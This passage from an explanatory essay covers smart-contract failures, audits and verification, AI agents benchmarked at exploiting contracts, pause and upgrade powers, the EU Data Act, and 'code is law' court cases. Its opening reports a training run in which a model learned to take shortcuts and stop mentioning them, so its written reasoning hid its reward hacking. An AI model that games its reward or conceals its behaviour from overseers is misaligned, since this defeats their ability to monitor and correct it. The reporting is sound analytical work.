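If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

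The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty could act only on signs of them, and it was easier for training to remove the signs than the shortcuts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a similar problem with human employees in 1991. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers spend more time on test practice and less on what tests do not measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa.

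The words about cheating suggest that the model could often tell a shortcut from what its developers wanted, and took the shortcut anyway. The robot in the vase example could not know that people value vases. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can often supply an unwritten term when asked, so part of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called for in 2018 now exists. But the worker with the boxes also had reasons to act on what she knew, while a score that favours shortcuts rewards a model for doing the opposite.

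Like these systems, a smart contract can satisfy a written rule and defeat its purpose. But a smart contract doesn't search for gaps between the two, so something else has to expose them. The DAO's contract had the same flaw for seven weeks before an outsider used it to take ether. At MakerDAO a market crash exposed the weak rule, and at Aave a badly designed update did. In the boat race, the training process itself exposed the gap by trying out possibilities and keeping whatever scored well.

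Samuel's reply to Wiener is therefore much stronger for smart contracts than for trained systems. A person wrote the line of code that paid Tomas. OpenAI chose the score but wrote no instruction to steer in circles, which came out of a search that no person carried out step by step. The trained system is closer to the monkey's paw, where the wish set the sum but not how the money would arrive.

Buterin's comparison with a superintelligent AI that searches every corner still partly holds, because people can do the searching. A public contract that holds $150 million gives strangers a strong reason to read every line. But its defenders can read the same code, which doesn't change while they study it, and an honest reader may find the flaw first, as someone did with The DAO's code for paying dividends. A trained system's behaviour, by contrast, can change with each round of training, and in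 Google's training run the written reasoning became a worse guide to that behaviour over time.

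## Can checks before release, or a way to stop the code, prevent such results?

Programmers can check a smart contract before anyone pays money in, using tests, audits by outside experts and sometimes mathematical proof. After release, people can stop the contract only if its programmers gave someone the power to do so, and whoever has that power may misuse it.

### Tests, audits and proofs

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. To test the escrow, the programmer might pay in 2 ether, move the clock forward three days and request Ines's refund. The request should fail. If the programmer has typed 14 hours instead of 14 days, the escrow will pay, which reveals the mistake. A test that moved the clock forward only ten hours would miss it. Programs called fuzzers try thousands of inputs automatically, but someone still has to define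 which results are wrong.

In an audit, specialists who did not write the code read it, compare it with the documentation and report possible problems. They can ask what "delivered" is supposed to mean, so an audit is more likely than a test to reveal the problem with the brick. But auditors have limited time and miss some problems.

Formal verification means proving that the code meets a stated property for every possible input and starting state, including those nobody thought to test. Developers write the property in mathematical language, and a program then tries to prove it or find a case that breaks it. A proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a test, but it covers only the properties the developers wrote down.

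### A valid proof and a wrong payment

One natural property is that money never appears or disappears. Let the payer have p, the payee q, and the payment be x. Afterwards they have p − x and q + x, and

(p − x) + (q + x) = p + q

No payment between any two accounts can change the total, whatever the amount. Now suppose the escrow's programmer pastes in the address of a stranger, Olga, instead of Tomas's.

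| | Ines | Escrow | Tomas | Olga | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The escrow pays Tomas | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| The escrow pays Olga | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The proof is valid in both cases, because the property does not specify who should receive the money. The programmer could add a second property, that the escrow pays only Ines or Tomas. That rules out a payment to Olga, but not a payment to Tomas before the parcel arrives, so a third property has to tie his payment to the courier's record. The escrow can satisfy all three and still pay Tomas if the parcel he sends contains a brick. A proof can show that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches what Ines wanted, or that the courier will keep recording deliveries the same way.

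The total did not change at The DAO either, since the attacker gained exactly what the fund lost. In the example of the clerk's ledger, the fund began with 100 units of cash to cover credits of 100. At the end, the member had received 30 and the fund had 70, so the total was still 100. But the other members had credits of 90, which the fund could no longer pay in full. An attempt to prove that cash always covers credits once a request is finished would have failed and pointed to the flaw, but somebody would have had to choose that property to check.

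In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe Vultron, a tool that checks something close to the first property, namely that the total of all balances in a single asset should stay the same. They point out that lending services break this rule in normal operation. MakerDAO, for example, creates new Dai whenever somebody borrows. The check can therefore flag a correct loan, and it can also miss a wrong payment that leaves the total unchanged.

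They also give the example of Compound, a large lending service that lost more than $80 million through a mistake in how it calculated yields. Its code had been through nine audits by leading firms and formal verification. Formal verification can correctly prove that code has certain properties and still miss such a mistake if none of those properties describes the calculation.

### What automatic tools flag and what they miss

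Oyente was one of the first tools to search contracts for flaws automatically. In 2016 it flagged 8,833 of 19,366 Ethereum contracts (46%), including The DAO. Its developers compared 175 of the flagged contracts with their source code and found 10 false alarms, according to *Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts*, a set of university lecture slides.

Very few flagged contracts go on to lose money. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2019) searched the blockchain's records for signs of attacks on 23,327 contracts that six research projects had reported as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited about 460 of them, or 1.98%. *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited* ran seven detectors on 136,969 contracts. The detectors flagged 4,364, but 75% of those could not be exploited. These findings are consistent with Oyente's low rate of false alarms, because a contract can contain the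 mistake a tool looks for without giving an outsider any way to profit from it.

Zhang and colleagues studied flaws that tools fail to find. They collected 462 serious bugs from 113 public contests, in which auditors compete to find flaws before a project launches, and 54 more from reports on contracts already in use. They kept those that an ordinary remote user could exploit, which left 341 from the contests and 44 from live contracts. Attackers had exploited 28 of the 44, causing losses of about $265 million, and researchers had reported the other 16 for a reward.

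The researchers then listed the kinds of flaw that 37 existing tools could detect. They counted a bug as detectable if any tool covered its kind, which assumes that the tools make no mistakes. Even so, 271 of the 341 contest bugs and 35 of the 44 bugs in live contracts were undetectable, or 79.5% of each group. To check this classification, the researchers ran two of the tools, Slither and Oyente, on the bugs. Neither found any that had been classed as undetectable.

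That figure makes the tools look worse than they are. Developers may well have already run them and fixed the bugs they found, so those bugs never reached the sample. The figure is better evidence of what remains after automatic checks than of how much those checks achieve.

The undetectable bugs differed between the two groups. The table gives three of the seven types.

| Type of flaw | Found in contests before launch (271) | Found in live contracts (35) |
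|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculations | 72 (27%) | 3 (9%) |
| Prices that a user can manipulate | 16 (6%) | 12 (34%) |
| Access by a route the authors overlooked | 25 (9%) | 8 (23%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that audits work particularly well against wrong calculations. Price flaws seem to get past auditors more often, and in the contests 12 of the 16 were each reported by only one auditor. The exact shares are uncertain because there are just 35 cases from live contracts, and attackers may simply prefer price flaws because they pay well. But it makes sense that these flaws are hard to find, since the code can look fine until someone considers what the market might do. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, points out that a contract can become dangerous without any change to its code, for example when fewer people are trading or its oracle reports prices late.

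Flash loans make such market conditions easy to create. A flash loan needs no collateral because the network cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. Flash loans have legitimate uses, but they also let anyone borrow a very large sum for a moment, so a contract's author may be wrong to assume that nobody could afford to move a price.

Tim Hall and Remo Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. They divided the attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that used a flaw in a service's own logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% afterwards. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises their study, which appeared in the *Journal of Financial Crime*.

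The shift is probably real but less clear than the percentages suggest. The largest attack took $197 million, about 16% of all the losses, so one or two cases can change the percentages a lot. Hall and Stieger called the attacks significant "but not existential", because in all but one half-year the losses stayed below 0.5% of the sums borrowed. Their loss data also cannot show how many attacks audits prevented.

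### AI systems as auditors

In late 2025 Anthropic and MATS, a research programme, tested AI models on SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models worked in a simulation, where the researchers could put a dollar value on each success. To exclude attacks that the models might have read about in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits* reports that the models reproduced 19 of these attacks. Anthropic valued the 19 at $4.6 million in total and took the result as a reason to use AI for defence.

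Every contract in that collection had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the test could not show how the models would do on ordinary code. A second experiment came closer to that, with AI agents searching 2,849 new contracts and finding two unknown flaws. For GPT-5, the flaws were worth $3,694 and the search cost about $3,476, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. That profit would hardly tempt an attacker, but the search cost only about $1.22 per contract, which an author with a single contract to release could easily afford.

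A single missed flaw can cost far more. According to Anthropic, an attacker took over $120 million from users of Balancer, a trading service, in November 2025 by exploiting an error in its code that rounded numbers in the wrong direction.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which measures whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit serious flaws. It uses 117 flaws from 40 audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The models did worse at finding and fixing flaws. On an initial set of 120, the highest scores were 45.6% for finding them and 41.5% for fixing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Newer models have probably passed these scores.

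OpenAI says the gap exists because an agent attacking a contract has an explicit goal and can keep trying until the money is gone. An agent looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, and an agent fixing a flaw had to keep everything else working. The gap also exists because it is hard to state what a contract is for. It is easy to measure whether money has left an account, but judging whether it should have left requires knowing what the contract's authors intended. An AI agent might have discovered MakerDAO's near-zero bids in advance if somebody had given it a simulated crash to work in, but somebody would still have had to decide that the bids were a problem.

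EVMbench has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its graders cannot reliably tell whether an extra flaw reported by a model is real, and that widely used contracts have usually had more scrutiny and may be harder to attack. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the reputation of human auditors, but its criticism is specific and others can check it. Wrong labels affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between GPT-5 and its successor, since both were tested on the same kind of task.

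Cheaper searches for flaws help authors most before release, when they can still fix what they find. After release, an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, but a defender who finds it can do little unless someone has the power to stop or change the contract.

### Powers to stop or change a contract

A pause is a switch in the contract's storage that its other functions check before they run. Only accounts named in the code can set it, and the authors choose which functions it blocks. Blocking withdrawals protects the remaining money but also stops honest users from taking theirs out. If the pause also blocks repayments, borrowers may be unable to save their collateral while its price falls.

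Users have to trust whoever can stop the code to do so for the right reasons, keep the key safe and be available in an emergency. Many projects divide this power, for instance by requiring signatures from three out of five people. A thief then needs three keys, but stopping the code in an emergency also means reaching three people. Even a fast response can come too late, since an attack with a flash loan is over within one transaction.

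An upgrade, usually made through a proxy, can repair the flaw as well as stop the loss. But whoever controls upgrades can also take the users' money by replacing the code, whereas someone who controls only a pause can freeze it.

Many projects therefore delay upgrades by several days so that users can read the new code and leave if they don't like it. Such a delay hurt Moonwell's users in February 2026, when liquidations continued while the corrected price waited for approval. In 2016, a delay helped The DAO's members by giving them time to arrange the hard fork. Authors cannot know in advance whether a delay will help or hurt users. One compromise is to let a small group pause the contract immediately but require a slow public vote for anything more.

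Limits can work without anyone having to make a judgement at the time. Suppose a contract holds 10,000 ether and allows total withdrawals of 500 a day. If staff notice a theft and stop it on the first day, the thief gets at most 500 ether, rather than possibly all 10,000. The limit also delays honest users. Someone with 2,000 ether needs at least four days to withdraw it, and if everyone wants to leave, the last person waits 20 days. The limit has to be part of the code, unlike the one at Knight Capital, which the firm's software did not enforce.

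Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. Under American rules adopted after the flash crash, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the day. These rules halted trading on the morning of 12 March 2020, the day MakerDAO's contracts began selling ether for almost nothing.

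A similar halt in MakerDAO's auctions might have given keepers time to find Dai. But ether trades on many exchanges, and no single authority can stop them all, so its price could have kept falling during the halt until the collateral no longer covered the loans. Halts can also frighten people into selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

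### Parity, Aztec Connect and NEAR Intents

The Parity wallet was a set of smart contracts for storing ether. Many users' wallets relied on one shared contract for most of their code. In November 2017 an outsider gained control of that shared contract and deleted it. The wallets still held about $150 million, but they no longer had working code to move it.

Even the person who had deleted the contract could not return the money, because no one had taken it. Parity's developers could not restore the missing code. Ethereum's users could have changed the network's rules, as they had for The DAO, but they did not. A check before release might have prevented the loss, since an automatic search of nearly a million contracts, published a few months later, flagged this one as vulnerable.

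People often cite Parity to argue that someone should have the power to intervene, but the case also shows the risk of that power. The shared contract could disappear only because it included a function for deleting it, and the wrong person gained control of that function.

At Aztec Connect, a discontinued privacy service on Ethereum, nobody could intervene in June 2026 either. Users of an abandoned service are especially vulnerable because its contracts keep running after its developers have left.

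NEAR Intents, a service for exchanging tokens between blockchains, was able to halt operations, and did so in October 2026 after an attacker took about $3.8 million. The attack was possible because, when certain transactions failed, the service refunded the tokens but left a false deposit in its ledger, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR Intents Says Smart Contract Flaw Enabled a $3.8 Million Exploit* (2026). As at The DAO, the payments and the records did not match. NEAR Intents recovered the full amount within 36 hours of discovering the flaw.

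The halt probably prevented further withdrawals, but it did not bring back the money. The day after the attack, the service published addresses for returning the funds and told the attacker, "We have identified you, sir." The attacker returned everything the following day with an apology (White, *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*). If the attacker had been confident of staying anonymous, the halt alone would have left users $3.8 million short.

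### The European Union's rule on stopping smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one that gives a repair company access to readings from a manufacturer's machines. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, it binds the vendor of an application that uses such contracts or, if there is no vendor, anyone who deploys them for others as a business. A rule like this would not have covered The DAO, MakerDAO or the Parity wallet, because they did not exist to share data.

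Smart contracts covered by the EU Data Act must resist errors and manipulation, control who has access, and include a way to terminate and interrupt them safely. They must also allow data to be archived and be consistent with the agreement they carry out, as Bundesnetzagentur's *smart contract*, a page from the German regulator, explains. Vendors assess their own compliance and issue a declaration. Blockchain developers objected to the termination requirement, which critics call a "kill switch", according to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act*.

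The switch is weaker than that name suggests. Under the Data Act's introductory text, which DATUREX reproduces, interruption and termination imply "mutual consent by the parties". If the escrow had followed this rule, Ines could have stopped the payment for the brick only with Tomas's agreement.

Article 36 is still in force, but the European Commission has proposed deleting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A June 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the deletion. The draft's reasons are that key terms such as "robustness" are not clearly defined, that no common standards exist, and that a stopping mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose ledgers nobody can change.

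The first two reasons are stronger than the third. Even on an unchangeable ledger, an author can build a pause into the contract before releasing it, and using the pause leaves all past transactions in place. But somebody has to control the pause, which is awkward for a public contract whose users don't know or trust one another. Companies that have signed an agreement to share data usually know one another, so the requirement is easier to meet in the cases that Article 36 covers.

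The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), by Brando Benifei, opposes the deletion. Benifei accepts that the legal uncertainty needs attention but argues that removing the whole article would leave a gap in the rules and take away "important minimum safeguards". The opinion is advice to the committees in charge and does not commit Parliament.

The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament should settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two sides will then have to negotiate a common text. Until they adopt one, vendors still have to comply with Article 36.

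## Is it theft to take what the code allows?

If nobody can stop a smart contract in time, the money goes to whoever found a way to make the contract pay them, and people then argue about whether that person may keep it. Some supporters of smart contracts say such a payment can never be theft, because the code is the whole agreement and the code allowed it, a view they call "code is law". Three American criminal cases have tested this view since 2024. Judges cleared the defendants of wire fraud in two, and in the third a jury took about two hours to convict.

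### From Lessig's warning to a defence

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made the phrase "code is law" well known in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He meant that software controls what people can do online, much as laws do elsewhere. For example, the internet service AOL let no more than 23 people into a chat room. The software blocked the 24th person instead of a rule threatening them with a penalty, so members could not gather a larger crowd there to complain about AOL.

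Lessig did not think this made the result legitimate. He listed code alongside law, social norms and markets as constraints on people, and pointed out that they can conflict. For example, copy protection can stop a reader from copying a passage even where copyright law allows it. Programmers were making such decisions without a vote or a court, so he wanted the public to ask who wrote the code and whose values it served.

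When Lawrence Lessig wrote that "code is law", he meant that code controls what people can do. Supporters of blockchains turned this into a claim about what people are allowed to do. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains their view that anything a person does with blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. Lessig wanted more public control over code, while many people who now repeat his phrase want less.

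A reasonable argument supports the newer meaning. The users of a smart contract may be anonymous strangers in different countries, and the code may be the only text they have all accepted. If a court could later decide that nobody had intended a payment, the recipient would have to guess how the court might rule.

A person who accepts that nobody can reverse a payment has not necessarily agreed to lose money to anyone who finds a mistake in the code. Most members of The DAO could not realistically have found the flaw in its code, and even the people who wrote and reviewed the code had missed it.

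The High Court of Australia faced a similar question in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). A man had closed his bank account but kept his card, and he used it to withdraw $200 from the bank's cash machine while the machine was offline. It could not check accounts offline, and the bank had programmed it to pay anyone with a card and the right number. The court upheld his conviction for larceny because the bank had not consented to the withdrawal merely by programming the machine to allow it.

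That reasoning applies to most smart contracts, since their authors do not consent to every payment that a mistake makes possible. It applies less well to The DAO because the fund's terms stated that its code took precedence, whereas the Australian bank had never told customers they could keep whatever the machine gave them.

### The letter to The DAO

The person who claimed to have taken The DAO's ether relied on those terms. In an open letter published on 18 June 2016, the day after the attack, the writer described finding a "feature" that rewarded members with extra ether for splitting, and said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether. The writer also said that a law firm had confirmed that this complied with American criminal and tort law, called any fork a seizure of legitimate property, and threatened to sue those who took part. Readers found that the letter's digital signature was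 invalid, so the writer may not have been the attacker.

The terms are the best support for the letter, but the code gives little reason to think the extra ether was a reward. The contract recorded each member's share and reduced it after paying out, which would be pointless if members could withdraw their shares as many times as they liked.

The letter's argument also justifies too much. The Robin Hood group used the same flaw to move the rest of the ether, so on this reasoning that ether rightfully belonged to them. The hard fork also resulted from software that most of the network chose to run. To call the fork theft, the writer had to rely on a law outside the code, and the other members could rely on the same law against the writer.

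### How Eisenberg borrowed over $100 million

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service built from smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, who was in Puerto Rico, used two accounts to take both sides of a bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on other exchanges. This raised the price that Mango relied on, so one side of his bet showed a huge gain. Mango's program let him use the gain as collateral to borrow other people's cryptocurrency.

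Suppose a trader has bet on 10 million tokens at 4 cents each. If the price rises to 54 cents, the bet has gained $5 million, and a program that lends 80% of the gain will lend the trader $4 million. When the price falls back to 4 cents, the gain disappears. The trader has no reason to repay the loan, and the other users have nothing to sell to recover the money.

Eisenberg took about $110 million this way and called it a "successful and legal trading strategy". But in 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

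On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. His reason for overturning two of them had nothing to do with code, though news reports often present the ruling as a victory for "code is law".

| Charge | Why the judge overturned the conviction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | Wrong place of trial | Prosecutors may try again |
| Commodities manipulation | Wrong place of trial | Prosecutors may try again |
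| Wire fraud | Wrong place of trial, and no false statement | Acquittal, unless an appeal court restores the verdict |

The US Constitution requires a criminal trial to be held where the crime took place. The government offered two links to the New York district, according to the law firm Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*. A company that worked for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO and failed because of the false price. Judge Subramanian held that neither event was an essential part of the crimes. He did not hold that people may manipulate prices on a blockchain. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that, when he ruled, the government could still bring the two commodities charges again.

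### Did Eisenberg lie to Mango?

The other ground does concern code. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deceiving someone about something that matters to the decision to pay. The government argued that Eisenberg had deceived Mango by using its "borrow" function, which implied that he meant to repay and that his collateral was valuable.

Judge Subramanian rejected both points. Mango had no terms of service, and he found no evidence that it required anyone to promise repayment. He thought the word "borrow" could just as well have been "access collateral". Mango's program had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not made a false statement to anyone.

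His answer on the collateral is persuasive. MNGO did briefly trade at the high price. Eisenberg had made that price misleading, but he did so by trading, which American law treats as a separate offence, market manipulation. That charge fitted his conduct better, and it had failed only because of where he was tried. Prosecutors often have difficulty proving fraud when manipulation involves no statements, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). They respond by arguing that the defendant's conduct was an implied lie.

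Judge Subramanian's answer on the word "borrow" is easier to attack. The government appealed, and argued in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that borrowing means taking something with the intention of giving it back. It added that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio above 0%" until they had repaid the loan. Such a guide is hard to reconcile with the judge's finding that Mango had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing".

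The guide may not be enough to win the appeal. It could only be describing how the program worked, since a lending program normally relies on liquidating collateral rather than on a promise to repay. Prosecutors would also have to show that such a promise affected whether the program made the loan, when it lent to anyone with enough collateral.

The government also compared Mango's program with software that banks use to approve loans. But a loan applicant usually has to state their income and can lie about it, whereas Mango's program looked up the price itself. The government's stronger argument is that people controlled Mango and could pause it, as they did after the loss. So there were people to deceive, although none of them considered Eisenberg's loans before the program paid them out.

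The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Until it does, other judges can follow Judge Subramanian's reasoning but do not have to.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Judge Jessica Clarke considered that reasoning in the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from other people's trading bots in 12 seconds.

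The bots made money from a practice called a sandwich attack. Many Ethereum transactions are visible before the network carries them out, so a bot can detect that a user is about to buy a token. Suppose the token costs $1.00. The bot buys first and pushes the price up to $1.02, the user buys at that price, and the bot immediately sells its tokens. The user pays more than they otherwise would have, and the bot's owner keeps the profit.

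Sandwiching works only if the transactions happen in the right order. Since 2022, computers called validators have taken turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum, and many of them get blocks built by others through software called MEV-Boost. The Peraire-Bueno brothers ran a validator. They offered the bots transactions that looked worth sandwiching, used a flaw in MEV-Boost to see the contents of a block early, and changed the block so that the bots bought tokens and could not sell them at a profit.

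Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud and launder money. After a three-week trial in 2025, the jury could not agree on a verdict. Jurors told Judge Clarke that the case had put them under great emotional strain and that some had broken down in tears, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

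The lawyers then argued about whether the brothers had lied. At a hearing described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors said the brothers had deceived in two ways, by switching their bait from a purchase to a sale and by using an invalid digital signature to make MEV-Boost reveal the block. A lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno answered that the bait included no promise about the order of transactions, and cited Eisenberg's acquittal.

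Prosecutors also argued that people who run a validator imply that they will follow the network's rules, which lawyers called the "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, feared that the theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

On 16 November 2026 Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers. Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, quotes her finding that the government had not proved "any material misrepresentations in the execution of their scheme". She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She wrote that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but that this did not make it fraud. The other charges failed because they depended on the fraud.

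The signature is the hardest part of the case for the defence. A validator normally signs to show MEV-Boost that it has committed to a block, so an invalid signature looks more like a false statement than anything Eisenberg did. Part of the answer may be that the brothers sent the signature to MEV-Boost, while the money came from the bots' owners. According to Toon, Judge Clarke was looking for a misrepresentation to the victims.

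She also limited her ruling, saying she was not judging whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". People who treat the acquittal as approval of the scheme therefore go further than she did. The brothers may seem more sympathetic because their victims were profiting from other users, but that does not answer either question, since a person can still steal from a sharp trader.

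The government probably cannot appeal the Peraire-Bueno acquittal as it appealed Eisenberg's. In Eisenberg's case, an appeal court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Peraire-Bueno jury reached no verdict, and in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not appeal when a judge acquits after the jury deadlocks. Eisenberg's case is therefore more likely to produce a ruling that binds other judges.

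### Uranium Finance and the collector's heist

Nearly six weeks before that acquittal, a jury in the same Manhattan court convicted Jonathan Spalletta of computer fraud and money laundering over two attacks on Uranium Finance, an exchange built from smart contracts.

*Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account. On 8 April 2021, Spalletta used a flaw in one of Uranium's contracts to withdraw far more reward tokens than he was entitled to. He repeated this until almost no reward tokens were left, taking about $1.4 million. Uranium then agreed to let him keep about $386,000 if he returned the rest. The two sides called this a bug bounty, the usual name for a payment to someone who reports a flaw, but prosecutors called it extortion.

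On 28 April Spalletta used another error, in the code that set how much a user could withdraw, to take about $53.3 million from 26 pools of tokens. Uranium ran out of money and closed. He spent some of the proceeds on rare Magic and Pokémon cards, Roman coins and a piece of fabric from the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which Neil Armstrong had taken to the moon. In February 2025 investigators seized cryptocurrency worth about $31 million.

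His defence was close to "code is law". Before the trial he told the judge that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). In closing arguments his lawyer said that the withdrawals had not damaged the exchange (Law360, *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*).

Law360's *Uranium Finance Jury Sees 'I Did A Crypto Heist' Chat* reports that the jury had also seen messages in which Spalletta wrote "I did a crypto heist". Prosecutors had earlier quoted a fuller version, in which he said that he had found a bug in a smart contract and exploited it, and that "Crypto is all fake internet money anyway." Such messages make it difficult for a defendant to claim that he honestly believed he was using a contract as its authors intended.

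The jury convicted him on 7 October 2026 after about two hours, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. The maximum sentences are 10 years for computer fraud and 20 for money laundering.

### Why the results differ

Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers were charged with wire fraud and went free, while Spalletta faces prison for what looks like the same kind of act. The results conflict less than they seem, because the prosecutors had to prove different things. American federal law has no general offence of stealing from a private person, so prosecutors must charge a narrower crime that fits.

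| | Mango Markets | Peraire-Bueno | Uranium Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the defendants got the money | By raising a price the program relied on | Through a flaw in MEV-Boost | Through errors in the exchange's contracts |
| Amount taken | About $110 million | About $25 million | About $54.7 million |
| Central charge in the dispute over code | Wire fraud | Wire fraud | Computer fraud |
| What prosecutors had to prove | A false statement that mattered | A false statement that mattered | Damage to a computer system without authorisation |
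| Result | Jury convicted, judge acquitted | Jury deadlocked, judge acquitted | Jury convicted |

Wire fraud requires deception, and it is hard to deceive a program that checks everything itself. If Tomas tells Ines that the box contains a camera but sends a brick, he has lied to her, and prosecutors can charge him with fraud even though the escrow code worked correctly. It is much harder to identify a lie if he says nothing and finds a way to make the escrow pay him twice.

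A person can commit computer fraud without lying. Some offences under the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, apply to people who get into a computer or part of it without authorisation. Another applies to people who send commands to a computer and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The 10-year maximum and the argument about damage suggest that Spalletta faced the second kind of charge.

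The statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, which is not the same as losing money. Spalletta's lawyer could argue that Uranium's contracts ran the same code after the withdrawals as before. Prosecutors could answer that his commands had left the exchange unable to pay its users, and that nobody had authorised him to do that. Both arguments are reasonable, and the verdict does not show which evidence persuaded the jury.

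Offences based on access would raise a different problem. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. It held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability under the statute depends on whether a person may enter a part of a system, not on why they do so. Anyone may call the public functions of a smart contract, so a defendant could argue that their access was authorised even if they misused it. This argument is weaker against a charge of damage, since permission to use a system does not necessarily include permission to harm it.

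The type of flaw does not explain all the results. Uranium's code contained plain errors, while Mango's program measured the price as its authors had designed it to. A rule that people may exploit a bad design but not a bug would fit those two cases, and it has some moral appeal. But the Peraire-Bueno brothers used a flaw in MEV-Boost and still won, and neither of the two acquittals depended on the distinction between a bug and a bad design.

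### What no ruling has decided

Both judges decided only that prosecutors had failed to prove a lie. Neither held that a payment is lawful because code allowed it, and Judge Clarke expressly left other crimes open. Spalletta's conviction does not establish the opposite rule, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. A judge can also overturn a verdict, as happened after Eisenberg's jury convicted him.

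It is also unclear whether Eisenberg or the Peraire-Bueno brothers would have been guilty of computer fraud, because prosecutors did not put that charge to their juries. Eisenberg's loans caused large losses for Mango's users, as Spalletta's withdrawals did for Uranium's. But if prosecutors had to show that Eisenberg damaged a system, they would have had to explain how he damaged a program that read prices and paid out loans correctly.

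Written terms might also change the result. Both judges mentioned that the defendants hadn't agreed to any. If Mango had made every borrower promise to repay and not to manipulate prices, a borrower who never meant to keep that promise would have told a lie prosecutors could identify. A service that follows "code is law" and publishes no other rules therefore gives its users less protection from fraud. But terms like The DAO's can also help a defendant.

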